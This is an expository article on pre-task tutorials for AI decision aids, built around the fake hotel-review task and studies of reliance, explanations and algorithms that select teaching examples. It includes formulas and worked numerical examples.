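# Tutorials and training before people use an AI decision aid: guidelines, examples and what users learn

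## What a pre-task tutorial is and what it can teach

An AI decision aid is a model that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives two examples, diagnosing prostate cancer and screening calls to child welfare hotlines. To decide well whether to follow or overrule the advice, the person needs some knowledge of the task and of the model. A pre-task tutorial is meant to teach both before the person starts on real cases or, in an experiment, on the test cases.

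A traveller reading a glowing review of a Chicago hotel may have to decide whether to believe a model that flags it as fake. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used an experimental version of this situation in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. Their data was an existing set of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by paid crowd workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple model trained on 80% of the reviews classified 86.3% of the rest correctly. Without help, people do little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Cabrera and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56% on reviews from the same set and cite an earlier result of 51%.

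AI decision aids often provide in-task explanations, information about the model's reasons that people see while deciding a case. In earlier experiments, these explanations had done little to improve accuracy, so Lai and colleagues tried teaching people before the task.

The explanations were mostly feature highlights, which were coloured marks on the parts of a case that weigh most in the model's output. Highlights are easy to produce for a simple linear model, because it has one positive or negative weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in the text. Lai and colleagues coloured the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights. Signed highlights use green for words that count towards "genuine" and red for words that count towards "fake". Unsigned highlights use one colour, so they show that a word mattered but not which label it counted towards.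 Larger neural networks have no single weight per word, so researchers have to produce the highlights another way, such as by fitting a small linear model that approximates the network near one prediction. Highlights can appear during the task, in a tutorial beforehand, or both.

### The task, the model and the division of labour

A tutorial can teach people how to do the task, such as how to tell an invented hotel review from a real one. It can teach which features drive the model's output, for example that the word "Chicago" in a review pushes the model towards "fake". It can also teach where the model does better than the person and where it does worse.

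Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make nearly the same distinctions using three functions. The function $f$ maps each case $X$ to its correct answer, and $g$ maps each case to the model's output. The third, $z(X)$, indicates model error and equals 1 where $f(X)$ and $g(X)$ differ and 0 elsewhere. People have their own approximations of all three, and on this account they understand more as those approximations get closer to the actual functions.

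Model error falls short of the division of labour, though, because it leaves the person out. A model that errs on 30% of some group of cases is still the better judge if the person errs on 40% of them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, put the person back in. On their account the person should use the AI's answer on case $i$ whenever

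$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h_i, y_i)] \geq \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer, $h_i$ the person's own answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the AI's answer and $\ell$ the cost of a mistake. In words: defer when you expect to do no better yourself.

Even perfect knowledge of the model's errors helps more in some tasks than in others. When there are only two possible answers, knowing that the model is wrong tells you the right one. Cabrera and colleagues also had people sort photographs into ten species of bird, where knowing only that the model is wrong leaves nine possible answers.

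A user can also learn how the model behaves without understanding the task. "Chicago" signals a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, having no particular places to mention. A traveller who learns this reason, and not just that the model counts the word against a review, can also see when the model will be wrong. Lai and colleagues give the example of a New York hotel, where a guest may mention Chicago to compare the two cities.

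How much a tutorial can teach about the task depends on how well people already do it compared with the model. Lai and colleagues distinguish models that emulate people, such as those that learn to recognise objects from human labels, from models that learn from records of real events and can discover patterns people may never have noticed. Spotting fake reviews is a discovery task and people start close to chance, so there is a lot to teach them about it. People already know what a traffic light looks like, so a tutorial for a model that finds traffic lights would mostly have to cover the model's weak spots. Mozannar and colleagues assume that the learner is already an expert whose skill at the task stays fixed, and they teach only when to defer to the model.

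### The same lesson as a rule and as a worked case

A guideline-based tutorial states general rules in words. Lai and colleagues took theirs from scientific papers on fake reviews and put six of them on one page, with a button that let the reader move on after 30 seconds. Two of the rules, in paraphrase, are that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband, business or a vacation, and that genuine reviews are more concrete and more specific about space, with words like "small", "bathroom" and "location".

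In an example-driven tutorial, the learner views or works through particular cases, with answers and usually explanations. In one case that teaches much the same lesson, the learner reads a review that opens "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", calls the room gorgeous, and promises a return visit, but gives hardly any detail to suggest that the writer was ever inside the building. After the learner chooses "genuine" or "deceptive", the screen shows that the review is deceptive and that the AI had predicted so, with "chicago", "my", "back" and "will" in red and "on", "that" and "very" in green. Ten seconds later, the learner can go on to the next case.

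A rule is general, so the learner has to work out what it looks like in a real review. An example shows exactly what the model picked up on, such as the word "chicago", but the learner has to work out unaided that the word belongs to a broader category, "things outside the hotel". Lai and colleagues also built a tutorial that combined the two, showing the rules for 15 seconds, then ten examples, then the rules for another 15 seconds.

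Rules and cases can each carry any of the three kinds of content. These are illustrative lessons for the hotel task:

| What the lesson teaches | As a guideline | As an example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "People who never stayed write about the trip; guests write about the room." | A review to judge, followed by the true answer |
| The model | "The model counts 'Chicago' and 'my' towards fake." | The same review with the model's prediction and signed highlights |
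| The division of labour | "Do not lean on the model for reviews under 50 words." | A short review that the model gets wrong and most people get right |

The weakness on short reviews comes from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who simulated an AI that was right on only 40% of reviews under 50 words and on 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. They told people about these weaknesses during the task, but a designer could also put the same statements in a tutorial.

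It is easy to miss what a tutorial leaves out. The model happened to be right on all ten cases that Lai and colleagues selected. The cases therefore showed learners a good deal about the task and the model but none of its failures, although it gets roughly one review in seven wrong. Judged by those cases alone, its record was perfect.

Onboarding is a pre-task tutorial that teaches people when to rely on a particular AI and when not to. In Mozannar and colleagues' version, learners answer selected cases, see how they and the AI did, and then write their own guideline for when to trust the AI on similar cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tutorial that gives learners the guideline instead. Learners look for a traffic light in a blurred road photograph with the AI's answer in view, and find out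 whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the region the photograph belongs to, which is a group of similar cases where one rule about using the AI holds. They also see a recommendation to use or ignore the AI in that region, along with the accuracy of people and of the AI there.

Learners in that study also saw a card of general facts. The AI was right on 78% of the photographs and people on 72%. The AI's accuracy was 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 86% on those with none, and 62% on those with between one and four. Learners can't use that last figure with certainty, although it looks like the most useful one on the card, because anyone who could count the lights in a blurred photograph would not need the AI to find them. The card's figure for roads with no cars, 83%, is easier to act on because a driver can often see whether there are cars.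 A rule about when to rely on the AI helps only if people can tell that it applies before they know the answer.

### One user and 100 decisions

Each of these lessons gives the learner a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how an AI works and on which cases it succeeds or fails. Reliance is a behaviour. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measure it as the share of the AI's recommendations that people follow. Trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

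Human-AI team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the person has the AI's help. If it is higher than the accuracy of the person alone and also higher than that of the AI alone, the team has reached complementary performance. (Usage varies a little. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) the phrase stands for a ceiling, the score that someone would get by combining the person's and the AI's information in the best possible way.)

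Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. A user follows its advice on 72 of those 80 cases and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. The user is right on those 72 cases and on the 5 where they reject wrong advice, because the only other answer is the correct one. Together, the user and the AI score 77, which is below the 80 the AI would have scored alone.

The user overruled the AI 13 times and was right on 5 of those occasions. That is the whole reason for the shortfall: in a two-answer task the team beats the AI only if more than half of the person's overrulings are correct. Here are the same user and three imaginary changes in behaviour:

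| Behaviour | Follows the AI when it is right (of 80) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72 | 15 | 87 | 77 |
| Catches more of the AI's errors | 72 | 7 | 79 | 85 |
| Grows warier in the wrong places | 64 | 15 | 79 | 69 |
| Follows the AI every time | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

If a tutorial helps people catch more of the AI's errors, overreliance falls from 15 cases to 7 and the team makes 72 + 13 = 85 correct decisions. If it instead leads them to reject more of the AI's correct recommendations, eight previously correct decisions become wrong. Total reliance falls from 87 to 79 in both cases, so a researcher who reports only that a tutorial made people rely on the AI less has not shown whether it helped. Jakubik and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two times in three and people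 follow it two times in three. Their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

Understanding the AI is also separate from scoring well. A user who follows the AI every time needs no understanding of it and overrelies on it as much as possible, yet still gains three correct decisions over the starting point. A user who reaches 85 may have learned where the AI fails, or may just have become better at spotting fake reviews and so disagreed with it more often in the right places. Someone can also know that the AI struggles with short reviews and still follow it because they have no better idea. Separate tests, such as asking users to predict the model's answers, can distinguish these cases in a way that final scores can't.

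Whether 85 counts as complementary performance depends on how accurate the person is without the AI, which the table leaves out. It does count for someone who would get 56 right unaided, but a specialist who would get 88 right alone gets three fewer right with the AI. Going from 56 to 77 is a large gain for the person, but the team is still less accurate than the AI by itself.

The 15 cases in which the user followed wrong advice may not all show reliance on the AI. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first answer already matched the advice. The user might have made the same mistake alone in 9 of the 15 cases, so that the AI's advice caused only 6 of the mistakes. To find out, experimenters ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20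 of the 22 studies they reviewed, but the studies differed in what they counted as overreliance. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts all 15 cases, while a newer view counts only the 6 in which the user dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

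## Experiments with explanations shown only during the task

The hotel reviews are convenient for studying why in-task explanations have improved accuracy so little. Experimenters know the correct answer for every review, and unaided people do barely better than chance, so any help that works should clearly raise accuracy.

### How the hotel reviews came about

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, built the first half of the collection. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to write one fake review. They gave each worker the name and website of one of 20 Chicago hotels and asked them to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review in a customer's voice. For the genuine reviews, the researchers took five-star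 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels and dropped those by first-time authors, which are more likely to be fake. They then picked 400 of similar length to the fake ones. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2013), in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, added negative reviews in a similar way, bringing the collection to 1,600.

A model can do well on this task using only single words. One such model classified 88.4% of the 2011 reviews correctly, and the best model, which also used word pairs and psychological word categories, reached 89.8%. Three student volunteers who judged 160 of the reviews scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%. They tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were fake. They also agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance.

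### What labels and highlights added

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested nine versions of the screen, each with 80 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker did three practice reviews with answers, then judged 20 more for five cents a review plus two cents for each correct answer. The help came from a linear model that was right on 87% of the test reviews.

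Some groups saw an explanation without the model's answer. The explanation was either highlights on the ten words with the largest weights, a heatmap that shaded the same words by weight, or a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan's highlights did not show whether a word's weight was positive or negative, because that would have given the answer away. Other groups saw the predicted label, alone or with other information.

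| Shown with the review | Share of reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone, for comparison | 87.0% |

Explanations without a label helped only slightly. The gain over no help was statistically significant for highlights and the heatmap, but not for the pairs of similar reviews.

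The heatmap looks more useful next to a label, where it added 10.6 points. But in this task people gain by following the model more often for any reason at all, since anyone who always followed it would score 87%. The heatmap group followed it on 78.7% of reviews. If $c$ is the share of correct predictions that they followed and $w$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$0.87c + 0.13w = 0.787 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.87c + 0.13(1-w) = 0.725$$

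which gives $c \approx 0.79$ and $w \approx 0.74$. People followed the model almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews would have scored 71.2%, so knowing when to follow it was worth little more than one point.

Other results in the same experiment also suggest that much of the effect was persuasion. A heatmap on randomly chosen words also raised the rate at which people followed the model, to 73.4%. The real heatmap did significantly better, so the choice of words mattered somewhat. Lai and Tan also tested false statements of accuracy. People who read that the model was about 50% accurate still scored higher than people who saw the label with no statement. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of that effect.

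Even the small gain from highlights without labels may have come partly from what participants learned in practice. One participant had noticed during practice that the fake review was full of "my" and "I", and then looked for the same pattern. Lai and Tan suspected that the highlights might have had no effect without the practice reviews, but every group did the practice, so their experiment couldn't test this. They proposed tutorials as a next step.

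### Why "Chicago" is hard to interpret

The word "chicago" is at the top of the list of features that Ott and colleagues' best model associated with fake reviews. Highlighting it is therefore correct, but a reader is unlikely to see why, because every hotel in the collection is in Chicago and a real guest could mention the city as naturally as a fake reviewer. Even a red highlight shows only that the word counts towards "fake". It doesn't explain that people who invent a stay resort to naming the city.

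Lai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had studied reviews with signed highlights, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as genuine or deceptive. One could not find "a rhyme or reason" in them. The words "I" and "my" may be even more confusing for a reader who knows something about lying, because earlier psychological studies found that liars say "I" less, as if to distance themselves from the lie. "I" is more common in the invented hotel reviews, and Ott and colleagues guess that the writers stressed their own presence to sound credible.

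Lai and colleagues explain cases like this by distinguishing tasks where a model emulates human judgment from tasks where it discovers patterns people don't know. A model that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime on bail, for instance, may discover patterns that no judge knows. Experimenters usually test explanations on discovery tasks, because people need little help with tasks where the model only emulates them. On this account, the results are weak because users can't make sense of the patterns in the explanations. Lai and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, since a model that emulates experts can still show a novice something new.

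*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gathers 29 results from experiments with in-task explanations. In 21 of them, the human-AI team failed to reach complementary performance. Many of the 21 come from discovery tasks, such as predicting reoffending or income, but others come from toxic-comment detection, where people already know what an insult looks like, and from two image-classification tasks. These results don't fit well with the idea that unfamiliar patterns are the main problem, because explanations should then work better where people understand the material.

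Sentiment classification is a similar case. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used two sentiment datasets and one logical reasoning dataset, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Most readers can see why "dreadful" counts as negative, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to account for the sentiment results.

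The distinction explains the confusion over "Chicago" but not the general weakness of in-task explanations. Complementary performance is a demanding test of the distinction, though. Fok and Weld list the hotel experiments as failures because the teams stayed below the model, even though people improved a good deal on their unaided scores. A fairer test would compare how much an explanation improves on people's unaided accuracy in each kind of task.

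A tutorial is a natural remedy when the problem is unfamiliarity. It takes a sentence or two to explain why a word matters, and a user who learns the reason beforehand can apply it whenever the word comes up.

### Effort, checking, trust and attention

Explanations take time to use, and the time may not be worth it to the user. In Lai and Tan's study, the slowest group had to compare each review with two similar ones. They took 14.4 minutes on average and did not score significantly better than people with no help. The fastest group, which saw the predicted label and a statement of the model's accuracy, took 8.3 minutes and had the highest score of any group. With two cents at stake per review, accepting the label was sensible. A tutorial can move some of the effort to before the task, but users still have to look for what they learned in every new case.

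Fok and Weld put most of the blame on something else. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze, where the AI answers whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit and marks the path it has found. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can trace a marked one and see whether it runs through a wall. The user can then catch the AI's mistakes cheaply and solve only those mazes alone. (The check is not complete, because a faulty path doesn't prove that no good one exists.)

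Users can't make such a check with a highlight on "chicago", which shows that the word influenced the model but not whether the writer stayed at the hotel. No other explanation drawn from the text could establish that either. As Lai and Tan point out, someone could copy a genuine review word for word, and the copy would still be deceptive.

The explanation allowed verification in all five results where Fok and Weld attribute complementary performance to explanations, and in none of the other 24. One of the five is the maze task, and the other four are question-answering tasks, in which a passage or an argument can show that an answer is right. Fok and Weld classified published studies whose results they could already see, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

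If they are right, tutorials have a limit that better teaching can't remove, because no lesson can teach people to verify from a review's text that the reviewer stayed at the hotel. But a lesson can give people better evidence of their own to weigh against the model's answer, such as knowing that guests tend to describe the room.

Explanations can also do harm. Bansal and colleagues found that they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The random heatmap had a similar effect in the hotel task, where it was useful because the model was much better at the task than the people were. When an AI is no better than its user, the same increase in acceptance adds about as many errors as it removes. A tutorial could counter this by showing the AI's mistakes along with its successes, but one that shows only successes might well make the problem worse.

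A last possibility is that people barely process explanations at all. Gajos and Mamykina argued in 2022 that users do not engage with an AI's help deeply enough to learn from it, and Fok and Weld list a lack of engagement among the proposed causes of the negative results. If so, using an aid for longer will not train people, however good its explanations are. Tutorial designers can address this more easily because they can make learners commit to an answer and then stay on the explanation for a few seconds.

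### Whether using an aid teaches anything by itself

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, measured what people had learned once the AI was gone. Their 132 participants solved logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects from a list of clues. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI help, and then alone again. The study randomly gave each participant no AI, an AI that revealed the position of one object on request, or an AI that revealed three. The AI was always right, and participants lost a fifth of a point for each request if they went on to solve the puzzle.

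Most people improved, and the median rose from 1.89 correctly placed objects per minute at the start to 3.35 at the end. But everyone, including the people without AI, saw the correct solution after each puzzle, so practice with feedback can explain the improvement. Access to the AI did not measurably increase it. People who could ask the AI for three positions were faster and more accurate while they had its help, but afterwards they did about as well as people who never had it. People who could ask for one position did somewhat worse at the end than the group without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$).

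Wu and colleagues also compared heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with non-users who had performed similarly at the start. In the final round, heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the matched non-users placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as the non-users matched to them. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups. Someone struggling in the middle round would have asked for help more often and would probably have done worse at the end anyway.

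The AI in this experiment revealed parts of the answer without giving reasons, so we can learn little from the results about what a good explanation might teach. But they are evidence against the idea that people learn a skill just by working with a system that has it.

Another way to make people think during the task is to have them answer before they see the AI's advice, a two-step order that experimenters also use to measure reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which this worked. Veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first, and Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance when users answered first than when they got an explanation in a single step.

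In contrast, answering first did not reduce overreliance in Spillner and colleagues' own experiment with 300 people, and if anything increased it. Participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four students, so its accuracy was 73%, close to the 70% that people had scored alone in a pilot. Explanations raised reported trust only when people had answered first.

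The way Spillner and colleagues made their explanations may have affected the results. For each student, they listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. A participant who stopped to read the explanation of a wrong prediction would therefore have found three reasons to believe it. Each participant also saw only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, which is a small number for measuring overreliance. The experiment still suggests that making people think first doesn't help much if they lack the knowledge to judge the prediction. A tutorial might teach them which facts about a student predict dropping out.

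### Where help during the task worked

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. People can still do much better with an AI's help than without it. In the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They had no tutorial, and their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped.

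Kong and colleagues explain such results by how much of the AI's evidence the user already has and how much weight the user gives to the AI. Advice can lower accuracy when it repeats what the user knows. In one example from their formula, a person is right 84% of the time alone, and an AI using only clues the person also has is right 76% of the time. If the person treats the advice as new evidence and gives it full weight, they count the shared clues twice and their accuracy falls to about 83%.

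In the actual data, the larger problem was that people trusted the AI too little, giving it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues calculated that the best overall level of trust would have gained people about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. If their model is right, a tutorial that only told people to trust the AI more would have added little to the 21 points they had already gained. To do much better, it would have to teach them something about the questions or about which answers to doubt.

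## Formal models of the learner and algorithms that choose the lessons

A tutorial has room for only a few cases. Lai and colleagues limited theirs to ten of the 1,280 available training reviews so that a session would fit into half an hour. There are more than $10^{24}$ possible sets of ten, too many to try, so a designer needs a rule for telling a good set from a bad one.

Lai and colleagues judged a set of examples by how many of the model's important words it displays. Mozannar and colleagues judged a set by how many wrong decisions about the AI it would correct, so they first had to make an assumption about how people learn from an example.

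### Covering the words that matter to the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It gets word weights for one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model around that prediction. Separate explanations do not give an overview of the model, so the researchers also proposed SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), which selects a handful of cases to represent the whole model. The hotel tutorial used this selection step. The tutorial's main model was already linear, so its own weights could be used instead of LIME's.

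SP-LIME starts from a table of weights, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in review $i$. Lai and colleagues set it to zero for any word outside the ten highlighted in that review. The importance of a word across all $n$ reviews is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

The square root keeps common words from dominating. In a linear model, a word has the same weight wherever it appears, so a word highlighted in four times as many reviews as another of equal weight is only twice as important.

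The algorithm then looks for a set $S$ of at most $B$ reviews that covers as much importance as possible:

$$\max_{|S| \leq B} \; \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(\text{some review in } S \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0)\, I_j$$

A word counts once, however many of the selected reviews contain it. Here is a toy collection of five reviews, A to E:

| Word | Highlighted in | Weight in each | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
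| "Chicago" | A, B, C | 3 | $\sqrt{9} = 3$ |
| "location" | A, D | 2 | $\sqrt{4} = 2$ |
| "husband" | E | 1 | $\sqrt{1} = 1$ |

Suppose there are two slots. SP-LIME fills them greedily, each time taking the review that adds the most coverage. It takes review A first because A covers "Chicago" and "location", worth 5 together. B, C and D now add nothing, so E takes the second slot and brings the total to 6. Greedy selection finds the best possible set here. It doesn't always do so, but it always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

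A learner could easily miss a word that appears only once, and education research has found that people remember things better when repetitions are spread out. Lai and colleagues therefore wrote a variant in which a word counts only if its first and last appearances in the tutorial are at least three positions apart. In the order A, E, D, B, "Chicago" counts because it appears in positions 1 and 4. "Location" doesn't count because its appearances, in positions 1 and 3, are too close, and "husband" doesn't count because it appears only once. This order therefore has a score of 3.

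No order of any four of these reviews scores higher. With a fifth slot, the order A, C, E, B, D scores 5, because "location" now appears in positions 1 and 5. "Husband" can never count, since only one review has it. SP-LIME's score does not depend on order, and any sequence that includes A and E would score 6.

The 63% guarantee doesn't carry over to spaced repetition. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a review never adds more to a long list than it would have added to a shorter one. With spaced repetition, review B adds nothing to the score in first place but adds 3 in fourth. The first three reviews always score zero, so a purely greedy search has no guidance at the start.

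Both methods choose cases using only the model, regardless of whether its predictions were correct, which is how a tutorial could end up with ten correct predictions. The cases came from the training data, where the model was even more accurate than on new reviews, but this could also have happened by chance. A model that is right 86.3% of the time gets ten random reviews all right about 23% of the time.

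The two methods also do not account for the learner. A word that every reader already understands can fill a slot as easily as one that confuses everyone. Lai and colleagues expected spaced repetition to work best, but when they tested the methods on people, neither did detectably better than ten random reviews.

### A learner who remembers cases

In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues modeled the learner as a predictor and a rejector. The predictor answers the task, and its skill stays fixed. The rejector, their formal version of a mental model, learns to decide whether to use the predictor's answer or the AI's.

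Before any teaching, the rejector is a habit, $g_0$. One plausible habit is to hand a case to the AI whenever your own chance of a mistake passes some limit. Each teaching example then overrides the habit, but only for cases that resemble it. If $K(Z, z_i)$ is the similarity between a new case $Z$ and the remembered example $z_i$, and $\gamma_i$ is how similar a case has to be before the learner applies that example, then

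$$r(Z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote of all examples with } K(Z, z_i) > \gamma_i & \text{if there are any} \\ g_0(Z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r(Z) = 1$ means "use the AI's answer". More similar examples have more weight in the vote. Imagine a question about a film musical. It has a similarity of 0.9 to a remembered question about a singer, where the lesson was to use the AI, and similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two questions about films, where the lesson was to ignore it. If all three are similar enough to apply, the vote is 0.9 against 1.1 and the learner ignores the AI. A question about football might resemble none of the three, and there the old habit decides.

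Without the limit $\gamma_i$, a nearest-neighbour learner would apply its closest example to every new case, however different the two were. A learner whose only lesson was about films, for example, would apply it to football. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a learner without limits on a photograph task. It performed poorly with fewer than about six examples, but with more it did as well as the learner with limits.

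Some psychological research supports the idea that people decide by recalling similar cases. Mozannar and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 study by Bornstein and others, in which people repeatedly chose between two options. The participants' choices seemed to draw more on individual past trials than on a running estimate of each option's value. That task is quite different from deciding whether an AI has understood a passage of text.

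### The greedy choice and its guarantee

To pick lessons for this learner, a designer needs cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person errs on each kind of case. The designer also needs a guess at the person's habit and a measure of similarity. For similarity, Mozannar and colleagues suggest the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts or images so that similar ones end up close together. The algorithm then works as follows:

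1. For each case, compare the expected cost of the person's answer and the AI's. The cheaper one gives the correct decision about whether to use the AI.
2. Simulate the learner's decisions after the lessons chosen so far, and add up the cost of the mistakes.
3. Try adding each remaining case as a lesson, with each possible limit $\gamma$, and keep the combination that lowers the cost most.
4. Repeat until the slots are full.

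The search in step 3 is finite because $\gamma$ may only equal the similarity between the example and some other case in the data. The designer can also require that at least a share $\alpha$ of the cases in the neighbourhood inside this limit have the same correct decision as the example. With $\alpha = 1$, every lesson holds for all cases in its neighbourhood. With $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm may choose a wide neighbourhood where the lesson is often wrong, as long as the lesson helps on balance.

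When $\alpha = 1$, the edge of a neighbourhood lies between two cases, one just inside and one just outside, that call for opposite decisions. The tutorial shows the learner both cases along with the example, to suggest where the lesson stops applying.

Greedy selection can miss the best set of lessons. Suppose lesson P corrects 10 wrong decisions, lesson Q corrects 5 of those and 3 others, and lesson R corrects the remaining 5 and 3 that neither P nor Q corrects. With two slots, the algorithm picks P first and then gains only 3 from Q or R, for a total of 13. Q and R together would have corrected 16.

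Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how bad this can get. If $L(\emptyset)$ is the cost under the untaught habit, $L(D^*)$ the cost after the best possible set of $m$ lessons, and $L(D_m)$ the cost after the greedy set, then

$$L(D_m) \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) L(D^*) + \frac{1}{e} L(\emptyset)$$

For example, if the habit leads to 30 mistakes and the best set would cut them to 10, the greedy set leaves at most 17. It always removes at least about 63% of the mistakes that the best set would remove, the same figure as for SP-LIME because the reasoning is the same.

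The theorem requires $\alpha = 1$ and a learner who adopts exactly the limits that the algorithm intended. Under those conditions, a new lesson can't make the learner's decisions worse. When it reaches a case that no earlier lesson covered, the learner switches from the habit to the correct decision. Decisions in cases already covered don't change, because all lessons that reach a case lead to the same decision. A new lesson also helps less as the list grows, because fewer uncovered cases remain for it to reach.

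The 63% follows from how much each greedy choice must reduce the cost. Together, the $m$ lessons of the best set would close the whole gap between the current cost and the best cost, so at least one of them must close at least $1/m$ of it, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ remains, which is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%. With two lessons, at most a quarter of the gap can remain, and the 13 out of 16 above is within that bound.

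If real learners overgeneralise, the argument fails at its first step. Someone who learns from a question about plants that the AI is bad at "science" will start to ignore it on physics questions where it was right. A lesson can then make decisions worse, and the theorem can't be used to work out by how much.

The guarantee also applies to the cases that the algorithm chose from. Mozannar and colleagues show that a more general problem, finding the smallest set of lessons that reaches a target on separate cases, is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

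### How simulated learners did

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated learners built to follow the model. The task was to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, which they sorted by computer into 15 topic groups. They gave a simulated AI and a simulated person separate error rates for each group. In the scenario that tested the method's robustness, the person was more accurate than the AI overall but handed over too many cases. They compared the results with those of an oracle that knows both error rates and always uses whichever of the two has the lower one.

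This table gives the distance from the oracle, in percentage points of accuracy, after 30 lessons:

| What the algorithm knew, or what the learner did | Gap to the oracle |
|---|---|
| Full information about the learner | 6.4 |
| No knowledge of the learner's habit | 6.9 |
| Full information, but the learner misjudges how far lessons extend | 9.7 |
| No knowledge of where the person errs | 13.5 |
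| No knowledge of either, and a learner who misjudges | 15.1 |
| No lessons, habit only | 16.7 |
| Person always answers alone | 19.8 |

With full information, the lessons closed about 62% of the gap between the habit and the oracle. This is close to the theorem's figure only by coincidence, because the result comes from the version with $\alpha = 0$, for which the guarantee need not hold, and because the oracle is a stricter standard than the best set of lessons.

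Teaching worked almost as well when the algorithm did not know the person's habit, but most of the benefit disappeared when it did not know where the person errs. The remaining gain over no teaching was about 3 points, with an uncertainty of about 5 points, so even that gain is doubtful. The benefit shrank because the correct decision depends on whether the person or the AI is better at a given kind of case, and an algorithm that has to guess how well the person does will often teach the wrong thing.

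But the algorithm's estimate of the person's error rate could be off by 25 percentage points in every group without a noticeable loss. A designer could probably get that close by having a few people do the task.

In this scenario, the algorithm with $\alpha = 1$ clearly beat random selection, SP-LIME and a method that spreads examples evenly over the data. When the algorithm could choose looser neighbourhoods, learners needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but its advantage over these simpler methods was smaller.

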